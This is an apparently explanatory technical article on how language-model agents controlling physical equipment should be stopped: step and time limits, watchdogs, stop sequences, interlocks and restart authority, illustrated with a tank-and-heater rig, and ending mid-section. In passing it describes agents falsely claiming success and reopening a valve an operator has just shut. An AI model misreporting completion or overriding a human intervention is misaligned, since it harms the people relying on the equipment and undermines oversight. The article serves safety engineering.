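# Stopping rules and step limits for language-model agents acting on physical systems

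## How a language-model agent runs a machine and how its run can end

A language-model agent is a large language model that repeatedly reads observations and chooses actions to take through software tools until its run ends. Many agents write and repair software, while others operate robots, laboratory instruments and, in trials, process plants. When a run on physical equipment ends, it may leave a valve open or a heater on. Stopping rules are the conditions that end a run. A run can end when the agent reports that it has finished, when it reaches a limit set by engineers, when a person steps in, or when a protective device in the equipment stops it.

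### The agent loop

A language-model agent runs a machine in nearly the same way that it works on code. The model receives a task and a list of tools, and replies with a request to use one of them. The surrounding software executes the request and returns the result, which the model reads before it replies again. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, illustrates this loop in its developer documentation with a bug fix. The model reads two files, edits the code, re-runs the tests, and finally sends a message that contains no tool call. The missing tool call ends the run, regardless of the message's wording.

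The harness is the software around the model that passes it observations, carries out its tool calls and applies limits. A step is one cycle in which the model receives an observation and issues an action, though on a robot arm one action may be a whole program of movements. A run lasts from when someone gives the agent a task until the agent stops acting on it.

Take a small rig as an example. It has a 100-litre tank, an inlet valve that admits 10 litres a minute, and a 6 kW heater. The agent must fill the tank to 60 litres and then heat the water from 20 to 55 °C, and it acts every 20 seconds. Filling takes 6 minutes, or 18 steps. The heat required is mass times specific heat times temperature rise:

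$$Q = m\,c\,\Delta T = 60\ \text{kg} \times 4.19\ \tfrac{\text{kJ}}{\text{kg·K}} \times 35\ \text{K} \approx 8{,}800\ \text{kJ}$$

At 6 kW that takes about 1,465 seconds, or just over 24 minutes and 73 steps. The whole job takes about 91 steps and half an hour. Each step adds 3.3 litres during filling and roughly half a degree during heating. These figures ignore heat loss, so a real tank would take longer. The agent needs only four commands to complete the task (valve open, valve shut, heater on, heater off), and in nearly all the other steps it reads a sensor and waits.

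### The layers beneath the agent

The agent has no direct connection to the valve. Its request passes down through several layers, which work at very different speeds.

| Layer | What it does on the rig | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Chooses an action, such as opening the inlet valve | Every 20 seconds |
| Harness | Relays readings and tool calls, counts steps | Once per step |
| Tool server | Translates a tool call into a controller command | Usually under a second |
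| Controller | Reads the sensors, drives the valve and heater | Milliseconds |
| Interlocks | Shut the valve or cut the heater at a fixed threshold | Milliseconds |
| Equipment | Fills and heats | Continuously |

The tool server determines what the agent can see and do. In Xia's (2026) Stuttgart dissertation, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, this role between the agent and the plant is filled by a digital twin, a software model that stays synchronised with the plant. The twin gives the agent a description of the current state and a set of services it can call.

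The gap in speed between agent and controller has consequences that control engineers can write down. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, model the arrangement as a controller running at millisecond rates under settings that a language model revises every few seconds or minutes. Call the settings from the model's *k*-th successful reply $\theta(t_k)$. The controller then uses

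$$\hat\theta(t) = \theta(t_k) \quad \text{for } t_k \le t < t_{k+1}, \qquad t_{k+1} - t_k \ge \tau,$$

where τ is the time the model needs to answer. In words, the last command stays in force until a new one arrives. If a call to the model fails or times out, nothing changes at the controller: when the connection drops while the rig's valve is open, the valve stays open. The new settings are also out of date on arrival, because the model computed them from readings taken τ seconds earlier. A wrong answer is a different kind of fault from a missing one, since it replaces the old command with a bad one. Du and Chan argue that a sufficiently robust controller can keep the plant within bounds if the model's errors are themselves bounded, but they offer this as a design template and do not claim a theorem.

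Plant engineers describe these layers with the Purdue model, which runs from field devices (level 0) and local controllers (level 1) through supervisory systems (levels 2 and 3) to business networks (levels 4 and 5). *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, describes language models as typically operating at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. An agent that opens a valve sends commands from those levels, or from near them, down to level 1.

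### Where such agents are in use

Few published industrial agents have reached operational use. In *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026) screened 2,341 publications and kept 88 that described an agent with a concrete application. On the nine-level technology readiness scale, they placed three quarters of the agents (66 of 88) at levels 4 to 6, which run from laboratory validation to demonstration. Only eight reached levels 7 to 9, where operational use begins. Helping users was a purpose of 71 systems, and control was a purpose of 23. The literature search ended in September 2025, and Henkel and colleagues point out that companies have reasons not to publish what they run in production, so the review probably undercounts mature systems.

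More recent accounts from industry are broadly similar. Krans and Idzikowski wrote in *Agentic AI in OT* (July 2026) that most industrial deployments were still in the earliest phase, in which the agent watches equipment and flags anomalies, and an operator decides what to do. This is the judgement of two practitioners at an engineering firm, who give no count, but it is consistent with the products on sale. Honeywell's control-room assistant, which Chevron and TotalEnergies piloted, warned of alarms 5 to 10 minutes ahead and left the response to the operator, according to Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant to enhance industrial control room decision-making*. In October 2026, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE announced agents that would recommend or initiate corrective actions, according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and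 HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*, but these are still in development. Research facilities have gone further, with agents working on particle accelerators and beamlines.

The AI system that has controlled a distillation column at the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, for more than four years is a reinforcement-learning controller, not a language model. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, sponsored by the vendor, Yokogawa, describes how engineers trained it by trial and error on a simulator of the column. The plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active throughout, and operators could switch the AI off.

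### What changes when the task is physical

A coding agent's files stay as they were while it waits for the model's next reply, but a physical system, such as a tank being filled, keeps changing. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, measured the effect of this delay when language models had to hold two small laboratory heaters at a target average temperature while a fan cooled one of them. A decision took 34 seconds on average and 73 at worst on the real hardware, compared with an average of 12 seconds on a simulated copy. They attribute much of the difference to the heaters staying on while the model computed. By the time a checking routine had rejected one proposal and requested another, the temperature had moved away from what the model expected, which led to more attempts and more delay.

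The simulation had been paused during each decision. That is a sensible way to get repeatable results, but it removes the difficulty that the hardware exposed, and any simulated test of an agent raises the same question of whether the process kept running while the model worked. The models were GPT-3.5, the GPT-4o family and small LLaMA models, all old by now, so the delays will not carry over to current systems, but they give a sense of scale. A 34-second decision on the rig would let in 5.7 litres of water, and a 73-second one 12 litres. The heater would add less than 2 °C even in the slower case. An agent at that speed could manage the heating reasonably well but would be a poor choice for shutting the valve at 60 litres, which is better left to the controller.

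Physical effects may also be irreversible. Nobody can restore a spilled reagent or an overheated sample the way a developer can restore yesterday's version of a file. Even the mild errors on the rig take time or effort to undo, since surplus water has to be drained and hot water has to cool. An agent that tries something, reads the error and tries again is using a method suited to software, where a failed attempt usually has few lasting effects.

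When a coding agent re-runs a test, it runs the actual code, but the rig's agent has to rely on one level sensor and one thermometer. If the thermometer sits next to the heater, it can show 55 °C while the water at the bottom is much cooler, and a stuck level sensor shows the same number whether or not water is coming in. Calculation is a weak substitute for the missing readings. In one of the heater trials, the model used the same formula as the calculation above, with heat loss left out, and Vyas and Mercangöz found that the models' predicted temperatures were 3.3 degrees too high after only 30 seconds. An agent that relied on such a prediction would switch the heater off early and report success.

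### Four ways a run can end

By default, a run ends with a completion claim, the agent's own statement that the task has succeeded or failed. A claim of success can be false. The run can also end without a real claim, because a plain loop stops at any message without a tool call. For example, an agent on the rig might write that heating is under way and that it will check again in ten minutes. That message would end the run with the heater on and no further checks. To distinguish these cases, GitHub's coding agent uses separate signals for the loop ending and for the model marking the task as complete. GitHub describes the second signal as best effort, since the model sometimes stops without sending it.

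A run can also reach a limit, usually a step limit, which is the largest number of steps or tool calls the harness allows in one run. A harness may also cap spending or elapsed time. Anthropic notes that without a limit, the loop continues until the model finishes on its own, which can take a long time when the task is open-ended. Designers choose what happens at the limit. Vyas and Mercangöz describe a framework that hands control to a conservative fallback or a human operator once the agent has used up its attempts at a valid action. In their heater experiment, though, the software applied the best action available when the attempts ran out.

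A person may intervene by halting the harness or by taking over the equipment directly. However, if an operator shuts the rig's valve by hand and the harness can't detect this, the run continues, and the agent may well see that the level has stopped rising and order the valve open again.

The last possibility is that an interlock trips. An interlock is a hardware or controller rule that blocks or stops an action regardless of what the agent requests. On the rig, a float switch near the top of the tank closes the inlet, and a thermal cut-out disconnects the heater. Here too, the loop can continue after the equipment stops. Unless the harness reads the trip signal and ends the run, the agent will keep sending commands to a heater that has no power.

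### Finishing and being cut off

Some of these endings mean that the task reached a conclusion, and others mean that something outside the task interrupted it. Early versions of Gym, a widely used library of simulated tasks for training agents, marked both with a single "done" signal. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a guide to the successor library Gymnasium, explains that this signal did not show whether the episode had terminated, for instance because the robot succeeded or fell over, or whether a time limit had truncated it, so users' training code often handled time limits wrongly. The library now returns two separate values. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that they are separate because the time limit lies outside the task and exists for practical purposes, such as keeping an agent from wandering in circles forever.

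When a deadline is part of the task, however, Gymnasium treats reaching it as termination. If the rig's water is useless unless it is hot within 40 minutes, a run that passes 40 minutes has failed. The same run is only unfinished if an engineer chose the limit just to keep costs down, and the water may still be good.

On a physical system, the harness has to record how each run ended, because the same result can call for different repairs. Suppose the rig's water ends at 50 °C. If the harness cut the run off at step 80, the heating was on schedule and the limit was too low. If the agent claimed success at 50 °C, the fault lies in how it judges completion, and a higher limit would not help. If the thermal cut-out tripped, someone should inspect the heater and the thermometer before the next run.

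Existing harnesses supply part of this record. Anthropic's returns a distinct result type when a run exceeds its turn limit, its budget or its allowed retries, and another when execution fails, which covers crashes that nobody chose as a stopping rule. These four types were developed for software work, and none identifies an interlock trip or an operator stopping the run at the valve, so whoever builds the rig has to add those. Versions of Anthropic's documentation also differ on whether the agent's closing message counts as a turn or only turns with tool calls do. If the closing message counts, a limit of exactly 91 turns would end the rig's run just as the water reached 55 °C, and the log would show an error and no completion claim even though the job was physically complete. The record therefore needs the final sensor readings as well as the type of ending. It also needs the positions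 of the valve and the heater switch, because a run that ends in the harness leaves both wherever the last command put them.

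## What stopping must do to the equipment

Ending the agent's run does not stop the process, because the controller keeps the last command in force. If the harness cuts off the rig's agent at 60 litres with the inlet valve open, the tank has room for 40 litres more and overflows in 4 minutes at 10 litres a minute. If the run ends at 55 °C with the heater on, the water needs about 6,300 kJ more to reach 80 °C, which the 6 kW heater delivers in about 17 minutes. The float switch and the thermal cut-out ought to act in time, but the rig would then be using its last line of protection for an ordinary event.

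Some laboratory equipment is designed to keep running after the program controlling it stops. Opentrons' *Temperature Module*, the programming guide to a heating and cooling plate for pipetting robots, warns that the robot does not switch the plate off when a protocol ends or is cancelled, so the user has to do it. The plate holds its target temperature, anywhere from 4 to 95 °C, until it receives a new target or a command to deactivate. This helps when the plate is keeping enzymes cold overnight, but not when it is drying out samples at 95 °C. The right action at the end of a run therefore depends on what the machine contains as well as on the machine.

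A stopping rule therefore needs an action as well as a condition that triggers it. The action must bring the equipment to a safe state, meaning one that stays harmless without further commands. *Safe use of work equipment*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, sets out a similar legal requirement for ordinary stop controls, which must bring equipment "to a safe condition in a safe manner". Under the guidance, the equipment need not stop immediately. It may come to rest in sequence or at the end of an operating cycle, and harmless parts such as a guarded cooling fan may keep running. The regulation covers controls that people operate, but its test suits a harness equally well.

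### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power.

| Category | What happens | Equipment it suits | Permitted for an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | The rig's heater | Yes |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then power goes off | A centrifuge | Yes |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and power stays on | A stage holding a sample in alignment | No |

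*Stop-categories (EN 60204)*, a note from the motor-drive manufacturer Lenze, describes how each stop category affects a motor. In category 0, the motor coasts down unless something mechanical stops it. In category 1, the drive slows the motor along a ramp and then cuts the power. In category 2, the drive slows it the same way but keeps powering it and monitoring its position. A robot arm may use all three, as Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes for its own arms.

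The heater has no moving parts, so cutting its power leaves only the heat already in the element. A centrifuge rotor may spin for minutes after losing power, but a powered drive can brake it. The sample stage would lose its alignment if its motors lost power, so they need to stay powered after it stops. The standard excludes category 2 from emergency stops because it leaves the drive energised, and an energised drive can still move, perhaps while someone's hand is inside the machine.

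A harness should rarely need the emergency stop. HSE advises against using it to stop equipment in normal operation, and reaching a step limit is normal operation. The harness can run an ordinary stop sequence and leave the emergency stop to people. HSE also says that even an emergency stop must stop the equipment in a controlled way, so that it creates no new hazard.

### When standing still is dangerous

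A multicopter drone falls if its motors lose power, so it needs power and a working flight controller to reach its safe state, which is on the ground. PX4, an open-source autopilot, has a mode in which an outside computer steers the aircraft. According to PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)*, that computer must send a proof-of-life signal twice a second. If the signal stops for longer than a set time, the autopilot leaves this mode and tries to land, or takes another action the owner has configured.

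A language model that takes several seconds to reply can't send a signal twice a second, so another program has to send it. PX4 accepts two protocols, MAVLink and ROS 2. Under MAVLink, the steering commands themselves serve as the signal, so the autopilot reacts when they stop. Under ROS 2, the signal is a separate message, and PX4's documentation warns that the autopilot will not trigger its failsafe if the steering commands stop while the signal continues. If the agent hangs while the other program keeps sending the signal, the drone may keep following the last velocity it received.

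Chemical reactions that give off heat pose a similar problem. HSE's *Control systems*, undated guidance for major-hazard plants, notes that such a reaction may need cooling, stirring or the injection of an inhibitor throughout. Losing any one of these can be enough to start a runaway. If the stirrer stops, for example, less heat reaches the cooling surface and the mixture gets hotter, which speeds up the reaction. Cutting all power to the reactor would therefore be the wrong way to stop it.

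HSE distinguishes passive protection, such as isolating the plant or removing power, from active protection, which requires continued action such as emergency cooling. Active protection works only while its electricity and water last, so HSE counts those supplies as part of the protective system. A reactor in the middle of a reaction may have no safe state it can reach immediately, but it can have a holding condition, in which a controller keeps cooling and stirring until the reaction is spent. That controller has to work without the agent.

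### Writing the stop sequence

The work starts with a list of the states in which a limit or a fault could cut the agent off. The list should include states that a competent agent would never produce, because runs often end precisely when the agent has gone wrong. For the rig, it looks like this:

| State at cut-off | What follows if nothing acts | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Valve open, heater off | Overflow within 10 minutes, even from empty | Valve shut |
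| 60 litres, valve shut, heater off | Nothing | No change needed |
| 60 litres, valve shut, heater on | Water heats by 1.4 °C a minute | Heater off |
| 10 litres, valve shut, heater on | Water heats by 8.6 °C a minute | Heater off |
| Valve open, heater on | Hot water overflows | Heater off, valve shut |

Having the heater off and the valve shut is safe in every row, so the stop sequence does not need to determine which state it started from. Many processes have no single condition that is safe from every state. A reactor can simply stop if the reagent has not yet gone in, but otherwise it needs the holding condition, so its stop sequence must read the equipment to determine whether the reagent has been added.

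The stopping sequence should be a fixed program that runs without the model, and it must run whatever happens. *How to interrupt/stop/abort a running plan & recover to safe settings* shows why, using a simulated X-ray shutter and Bluesky, a Python library that executes measurement plans. The guide comes from BCDA-APS, the beamline controls group at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The example plan opens the shutter, takes a reading and closes the shutter. When the plan failed halfway, it never reached the command to close the shutter, so the shutter stayed open. After the group added a final routine that runs however the plan ends, the same failure left the shutter closed.

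The harness must also send the right stop command for each system, because the same command can run the clean-up in one and skip it in another. In Bluesky, "abort" and "stop" both run the clean-up, and "halt" skips it. In TestStand, a program for automated product testing, "terminate" runs the clean-up steps and "abort" skips them, according to NI's *Terminating and Aborting Executions*. Pausing does not replace clean-up. NSLS-II's *state machine*, part of the Bluesky documentation, explains that the software stops every motor it has touched before it returns control to the user. Heaters and shutters are not motors, so a pause may leave them on or open.

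A sequence for the rig could run as follows:

1. Refuse further commands from the agent.
2. Switch the heater off.
3. Shut the inlet valve.
4. Measure the heater current, and read the level twice, 30 seconds apart.
5. If current still flows or the level has risen, cut the rig's power and alert an operator.
6. Record the readings, the valve and heater positions, and the reason for the stop.

Blocking the agent comes first because it might otherwise reopen the valve on its next step. British regulations likewise require a stop control to take priority over any control that starts the machine. The heater goes off before the valve shuts, so that a slow or jammed valve can't leave an element heating in a nearly empty tank. BCDA-APS also cautions that order may matter, and that the program may have to wait for one setting to take effect before changing the next. Its example records the instrument's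 settings before a plan and restores them afterwards, one at a time in reverse order. The heater is an exception because the routine always turns it off, even if it was on at the start.

The fourth step includes readings because a command can fail. HSE recommends measuring a failure as directly as possible. For a stirrer, for example, this means measuring torque, because the shaft still turns after the blades have come off. On the rig, an open valve would add 5 litres between the two level readings, which would be easy to see unless the sensor is stuck. In a BCDA-APS example of a plan that aborts itself, the printed log shows the clean-up routine starting and the shutter still reading "open" when the plan finishes. A harness that recorded only the command would have logged the shutter as closed.

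Cutting the power to a valve helps only if the valve then moves to its safe position by itself. HSE recommends actuators that move to the tripped position when they lose power or signal, such as one with a spring that pushes a valve shut. A cooling-water valve on a reactor would need a spring that pushes it open. It's also unwise to rely mainly on the operator to stop the equipment, because HSE assumes that, even in a well-designed system, an operator typically fails to take the correct action about one time in ten.

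### Setting the watchdog

A crashed harness can't run its own stop sequence, but a watchdog timer can still put the equipment in a safe state when valid commands or signals stop arriving. The watchdog belongs in the controller or the device, so that it keeps working if the computer fails or loses its connection. The manual for an IKA hotplate stirrer lists a crashed operating system, a power failure in the PC and a faulty cable as possible causes of lost communication. The user can set this device's watchdog to between 20 and 1,500 seconds. It can either switch off heating and stirring or change to a preset safe speed and temperature, which suits a mixture that must keep moving.

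The right setting follows from how fast the process moves and how much room it has. In the worst case, contact fails immediately after a valid command, and the process then runs for the whole watchdog time $T_w$ plus the time $t_a$ that the stop takes to act. At a rate $r$, with a margin $M$ before harm, this requires $r(T_w + t_a) \le M$. The watchdog must also be longer than $g$, the longest normal gap between commands, or it will interrupt healthy runs. Together:

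$$g < T_w \le \frac{M}{r} - t_a$$

The rig's valve closes almost at once, so $t_a$ is close to zero. A 60-second watchdog then allows at most 10 litres beyond the last valid command. If that command arrived at 60 litres, the level reaches at most 70. The 40 litres of room above the target would permit a timeout of up to 240 seconds, but the watchdog should act before the float switch at 90 litres, which limits the timeout to 180 seconds. The heater adds only 1.4 °C in a minute, so the timeout should be based on the flow through the valve.

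The lower bound on the watchdog's timeout depends on how long the agent can take to respond. If the agent sends a command every 20 seconds, a 60-second watchdog won't trip over one missed reply, but it would trip during a decision as long as the slowest in the heater experiment by Vyas and Mercangöz, which took 73 seconds. An agent that slow would need a timeout of perhaps 90 seconds, which would let in up to 15 litres, and the rig has room for that. On a tank that filled four times as fast, 90 seconds would let in up to 60 litres and no setting would satisfy both bounds, so either the agent would have to get faster or the controller would have to take over the filling.

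Manufacturers' rules of thumb may assume a controlling program that is faster than a language model. The manual for IKA's labworldsoft control software requires a time-out at least 20 times the sampling interval. For an agent that samples every 20 seconds, this comes to 400 seconds, or 67 litres. If the harness instead signals the controller every second, the rule permits a 20-second watchdog. That signal shows only that the harness is running, which is the same problem as with the drone, so the harness also needs its own timer and must stop signalling once the agent has sent nothing for, say, 60 seconds. The two delays add up to 80 seconds, or about 13 litres.

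Another option is to give the risky command an expiry time. If the agent can only open the valve for 30 seconds at a time, at most 5 litres can flow after the connection is lost. The agent then has to keep renewing the command while it fills the tank.

Neither method detects an agent that keeps sending valid but wrong commands. If any tool call resets the watchdog, an agent that reads the thermometer every 20 seconds will keep resetting it while the tank overflows. Something has to monitor the process itself. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a separate software layer that monitors a robot's actions as they happen, interrupts them and starts recovery or hands over to a person. In 1,000 randomised simulation trials, the share of cases in which unsafe execution continued after conditions changed fell from 100% without the layer to 22.2% with it. The first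 figure is 100% because a system without monitoring during execution cannot detect such a change. Even in simulation, the monitor missed enough cases that the rig would still need its float switch.

### Who may restart

Once the equipment is safe, it should not start again by itself. HSE's guidance on work equipment says that resetting an interlock should not normally be enough to restart a machine, and that someone should also have to operate the start control. A start command from a keyboard should also need some form of confirmation. For process plant, HSE says trips should not reset themselves without adequate justification.

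British regulations exempt restarts that are part of an automatic device's normal operating cycle. This exemption could plausibly cover an agent's retry after a run that reached its step limit with every reading in range, so on the rig the harness could reasonably begin a new run. Applying it after a protective trip is hard to defend, because a trip is not part of a normal cycle. If the watchdog acted, an operator should find out why the signals stopped before any restart. If the thermal cut-out acted, the person responsible for the heater should decide whether to restart. The agent should have no tool that resets the watchdog or the cut-out.

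Automatic resumption is sometimes appropriate. Bluesky can suspend a measurement when the X-ray shutter closes and resume it after the shutter reopens, with a 5-second delay in the BCDA-APS example. For a simple detector reading, the interruption has little effect beyond the delay. But a half-finished reaction or a cooling tank changes during the stop, and the agent's conversation history still describes its earlier state. Any new run should therefore begin with fresh readings.

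The equipment must also enforce restart authority, or a second program can start the machine. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on agents in use at the Advanced Photon Source. They recommend one lock for each instrument, shared by agents, scripts and graphical interfaces, so that only the lock's holder can move the instrument. The lock records its holder and expires safely if the holder fails, and an operator can revoke it. The stop sequence can then take the lock from the agent, and whoever is allowed to grant it again decides whether to restart.

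### Jobs that outlive the run

Some tool calls start work that lasts minutes or hours, such as a long scan. Du and colleagues describe a harness that waits a set time for a result and then gives the agent an interim reply with a job number. The job continues in the background, and the agent gets its result later. If the run has ended by then, the harness should not pass the result to an unrelated conversation. The job may still be moving motors after the run ends, and its record must survive. Du and colleagues want that record to hold the accepted request, its identity, any cancellation and the eventual outcome. They note that the record must be stored outside the harness's memory, because a crash would erase it there.

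If the harness marks a filling job as cancelled as soon as it asks the controller to stop, the log may show the job as finished while water is still running in. Du and colleagues advise reporting a cancellation as complete only after the service that executes the job confirms it.

The same caution applies before sending a job again, because a missing reply does not mean the request failed. Suppose the rig's agent asks the controller to add 60 litres and the connection drops before the answer arrives. If a new run repeats the request, the controller will try to put 120 litres into a 100-litre tank. Du and colleagues recommend that the harness check with the controller before resending. It also helps to word commands so that repeating them does no harm, for example "fill to 60 litres" instead of "add 60 litres". Even then, an operation that spans several systems may finish in one and fail in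 another, and Du and colleagues recommend keeping explicit records of these partial failures. Much of this is design advice, and they do not report a facility-wide system that already works this way.

A stop sequence must also account for queued plans. At the Advanced Photon Source, agents can add plans to a queue that a separate server executes, so a plan may begin after the agent that requested it is no longer running. The server also rejects commands to change a device while a plan is running. This keeps an agent from moving a motor in the middle of a scan, but it would also block a stop sequence that tried to switch off a heater through the server. The stop sequence has to keep the queue from starting new plans and end the current plan before sending its own commands, or else control the heater another way.

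Some jobs should continue after the agent's run ends. A scan with fixed limits and a final routine that closes the shutter can finish by itself, and stopping it would waste the beam time. But a job should stop when the agent does if it would otherwise leave a heater on until the agent returned to check it. The engineer has to decide this for each tool in advance, because at cut-off the harness has only the job's name and number.

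## Setting limits on steps, time and retries

When an agent does not finish on its own, a limit has to start the stop sequence. Most harnesses count steps. Engineers can also limit tool calls, elapsed time, the time an actuator spends moving or switched on, retries of one action, the rate of commands, and the total change in a setpoint (the target value a controller holds). Each limit contains a different kind of failure, so equipment usually needs several.

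### What each limit bounds

| Limit | Failure it bounds | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | An agent that loops without finishing | One step with a large effect |
| Tool calls | Many calls packed into one step | One long or powerful call |
| Wall-clock time | Slow or hung runs | Fast damage within the time |
| Time in motion | Overfilling, overheating, wear | A single harmful movement |
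| Retries per action | Repeating a command that can't work | Small variations on the same command |
| Command rate | Rapid switching, or a new change before the last has taken effect | Slow drift in the wrong direction |
| Total change in a setpoint | Small changes that add up | A bad value within the total |

On the rig, filling to 60 litres takes 6 minutes with the valve open. If the controller limits total open-valve time to 7 minutes, at most 70 litres can enter an empty tank, even when the level sensor is stuck and the agent keeps requesting more water. The controller has to carry the time already used from one run to the next, because two runs of 7 minutes each would let in 140 litres. The count should reset to zero only when someone drains the tank.

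A setpoint needs more than one limit for much the same reason. Suppose the rig's agent chooses a target temperature, the controller holds it, and no single change may exceed 5 °C. An agent that acts every 20 seconds can still raise the target from 55 to 80 °C in under two minutes by making five changes. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a fuller set of limits on a real plant, a low-humidity air-handling system of the kind that serves industrial dry rooms. Every command from the agent passes through the same code, which checks that the run may change this setting, that the value is within its range, and that no person has written to the plant recently. The code then applies absolute limits, a maximum step size, hourly and cumulative limits on change, and a waiting time between changes. If the command passes, the code writes the value and reads it back. It records every command, whether accepted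 or not. The check for recent human changes addresses a problem from the first section, where the agent reopens a valve that an operator has just shut.

Changes that are each permitted can together shut down a plant. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, connected language models to a simulated reactor and distillation column and injected faults. In one scenario, a hydrogen vent valve gradually lost capacity, and an agent whose proposals were not checked could act every five minutes. It repeatedly cut the feed and changed the pressure setpoint. Each command was within its permitted range, but together they upset the balance between reactor and column, and the plant tripped on a low drum level after the original fault had gone. An hourly or cumulative limit is meant to prevent this kind of failure, but Vyas and Mercangöz did not test one.

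A step limit bounds the number of actions, so it bounds harm only if something else bounds the effect of each action. If a run has at most $N$ steps and no step can have an effect larger than $e_{\max}$, then

$$E_{\text{total}} \le N\, e_{\max}.$$

When one step can start a program that moves a robot arm 500 times, $e_{\max}$ has no useful value, and a limit of ten steps permits 5,000 movements. Some harnesses also allow several tool calls in a step. Even when $e_{\max}$ is small, multiplying it by the number of steps can give too large a total. If the rig's agent can open the valve for only 30 seconds at a time, each command lets in 5 litres, but 91 steps could let in 455, so the rig needs a limit on total opening time to protect the floor.

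### What agent frameworks do at the limit

OpenAI's *Running agents*, the guide to its Agents SDK, describes a limit on turns. A turn is one call to the model plus any tool calls in the model's reply. When a run exceeds the limit, the SDK raises an exception, which ends the program unless the developer's code catches it. Tessl's *core agents*, a third-party copy of the documentation for version 0.6.0, gives the default as 10 turns. Under that default, the rig's run would end after 3 minutes and 20 seconds, with 33 litres in the tank and the valve open.

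Developers can instead supply a function that runs at the limit and returns a chosen final output. OpenAI's example returns a message that the agent could not finish within the turn limit. This is friendlier to the user but makes a cut-off run look like a normal ending, so the harness has to record the limit separately. The stop sequence belongs in a final routine that executes however the run ends, as with the X-ray shutter in the previous section. If it were in the limit function, it could be skipped, because OpenAI's guide lists the turn limit as the only event that function handles, and a malformed model reply or a tool timeout can raise a different exception.

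LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, represents an agent as a graph of functions and limits the number of steps through it. According to LangChain's *GraphRecursionError*, exceeding the limit raises an error, and developers can set a higher limit for a run. These steps are smaller than the ones counted on the rig. If one node calls the model and another calls the tools, each cycle of observation and action takes two steps, so the rig's 91 cycles need a limit above 182. LangChain's *GRAPH RECURSION LIMIT* advises developers who did not expect many iterations to look for an endless cycle before raising the limit, but notes that a complex graph may reach the default limit naturally.

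Anthropic's harness, described in the first section, runs until the model finishes unless the developer sets a limit. Bernstein, a smaller framework, calculates a turn limit from the complexity of the task, the speed of the model and the time allowed, according to its *Explicit max_turns on task create*. A fast model therefore gets more turns than a slow one in the same time. A developer can override the calculated limit with a fixed number, for instance to make a test repeatable.

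These defaults protect against runaway loops and bills, but none is based on the equipment an agent might control, such as a tank or a heater. Whoever connects the framework to equipment should replace them.

### Choosing a number from past runs

A reasonable step limit lets nearly all successful runs finish. Engineers usually set it at a high percentile, such as the 90th or 95th, of the number of steps in successful runs. They should confirm each success by checking the equipment, because the agent may wrongly report that it succeeded.

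The method goes wrong when an earlier limit has already cut off the longer runs. Suppose the rig has completed 40 trial runs, with lengths that vary because the water supply is colder on some days. Half had a limit of 100 steps and half a limit of 150:

| Limit during the trial | Runs | Finished by step 100 | Finished later | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 20 | 14 | – | 6 |
| 150 steps | 20 | 14 | 4, at steps 108, 115, 122 and 130 | 2 |

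Among the 32 successes, the 90th percentile is 108 steps. But this ignores the six runs that were still heating at step 100, most of which would have finished later. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool in medical statistics, includes them for as long as they lasted. It estimates the share of runs still unfinished after $n$ steps as

$$S(n) = \prod_{n_i \le n}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{r_i}\right),$$

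where $d_i$ runs finish at length $n_i$ and $r_i$ runs were still going just before. After 100 steps, 12 of the 40 runs are unfinished, so $S = 0.30$. Only six of those runs could continue, and four of them finish one by one:

$$S(130) = 0.30 \times \tfrac{5}{6} \times \tfrac{4}{5} \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.10.$$

The corrected 90th percentile is 130 steps. A limit of 108 steps, which was based on the successful runs alone, would cut off an estimated quarter of runs. These trials are not enough to estimate the 95th percentile, because two runs were still unfinished at step 150. The 130-step estimate is based on six runs, and more trials with a generous limit would improve it.

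The correction assumes that the runs cut off at 100 would have continued like the others. That is reasonable if the temperature was rising normally when the limit was reached. If the heater had failed, the run would never have finished, and the limit should not be set to allow for it. Someone has to check the sensor log of each cut-off run to see whether it was slow or had stopped making progress.

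The number of steps a job takes also depends on the model. In the heater experiment from the first section, steps on real hardware took an average of 34 seconds. At that pace, an agent would complete the rig's half-hour job in about 54 steps, and a limit of 130 steps would give it 74 minutes. With the same limit, an agent that acts every 20 seconds would have 43 minutes. The water heats at the same rate in both cases, so only a limit in minutes can stay the same when the model changes.

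Suppose an engineer set the limit at 50 steps because that seemed like plenty. Filling uses 18 steps, and the remaining 32 give the heater 640 seconds, enough to bring the water to about 35 °C. Every normal run would end at that point with the heater still on. The log would contain no successful runs, so the engineer would have no run lengths to use in choosing a better limit.

Raising the limit to 130 would work, but the agent would spend most of those steps reading a thermometer and deciding to wait. A better fix is a tool that heats the water to a given temperature and then returns. The agent makes one call, the controller switches the heater off at 55 °C without waiting for the agent's next step, and the whole run takes about 20 steps. The limit of 50 is now generous, and a run that reaches it has probably gone wrong. Without the tool, an agent that was stuck for 50 steps could look much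 like one that was waiting for water to heat.

The new tool needs its own time limit, and it must switch the heater off when the time is up. With a 30-minute limit, the heater can warm 60 litres of water by at most 43 °C, so the water stays below about 63 °C even if the thermometer is broken. The harness's timeout for the tool call must be longer than the tool's limit, because otherwise the harness could end the call while the controller carried on heating.

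### Rejecting an action and asking again

In several studies of chemical processes, the harness checks each proposed action before it reaches the equipment. If an action fails the check, the harness sends the model the reason and prompts it for another proposal.

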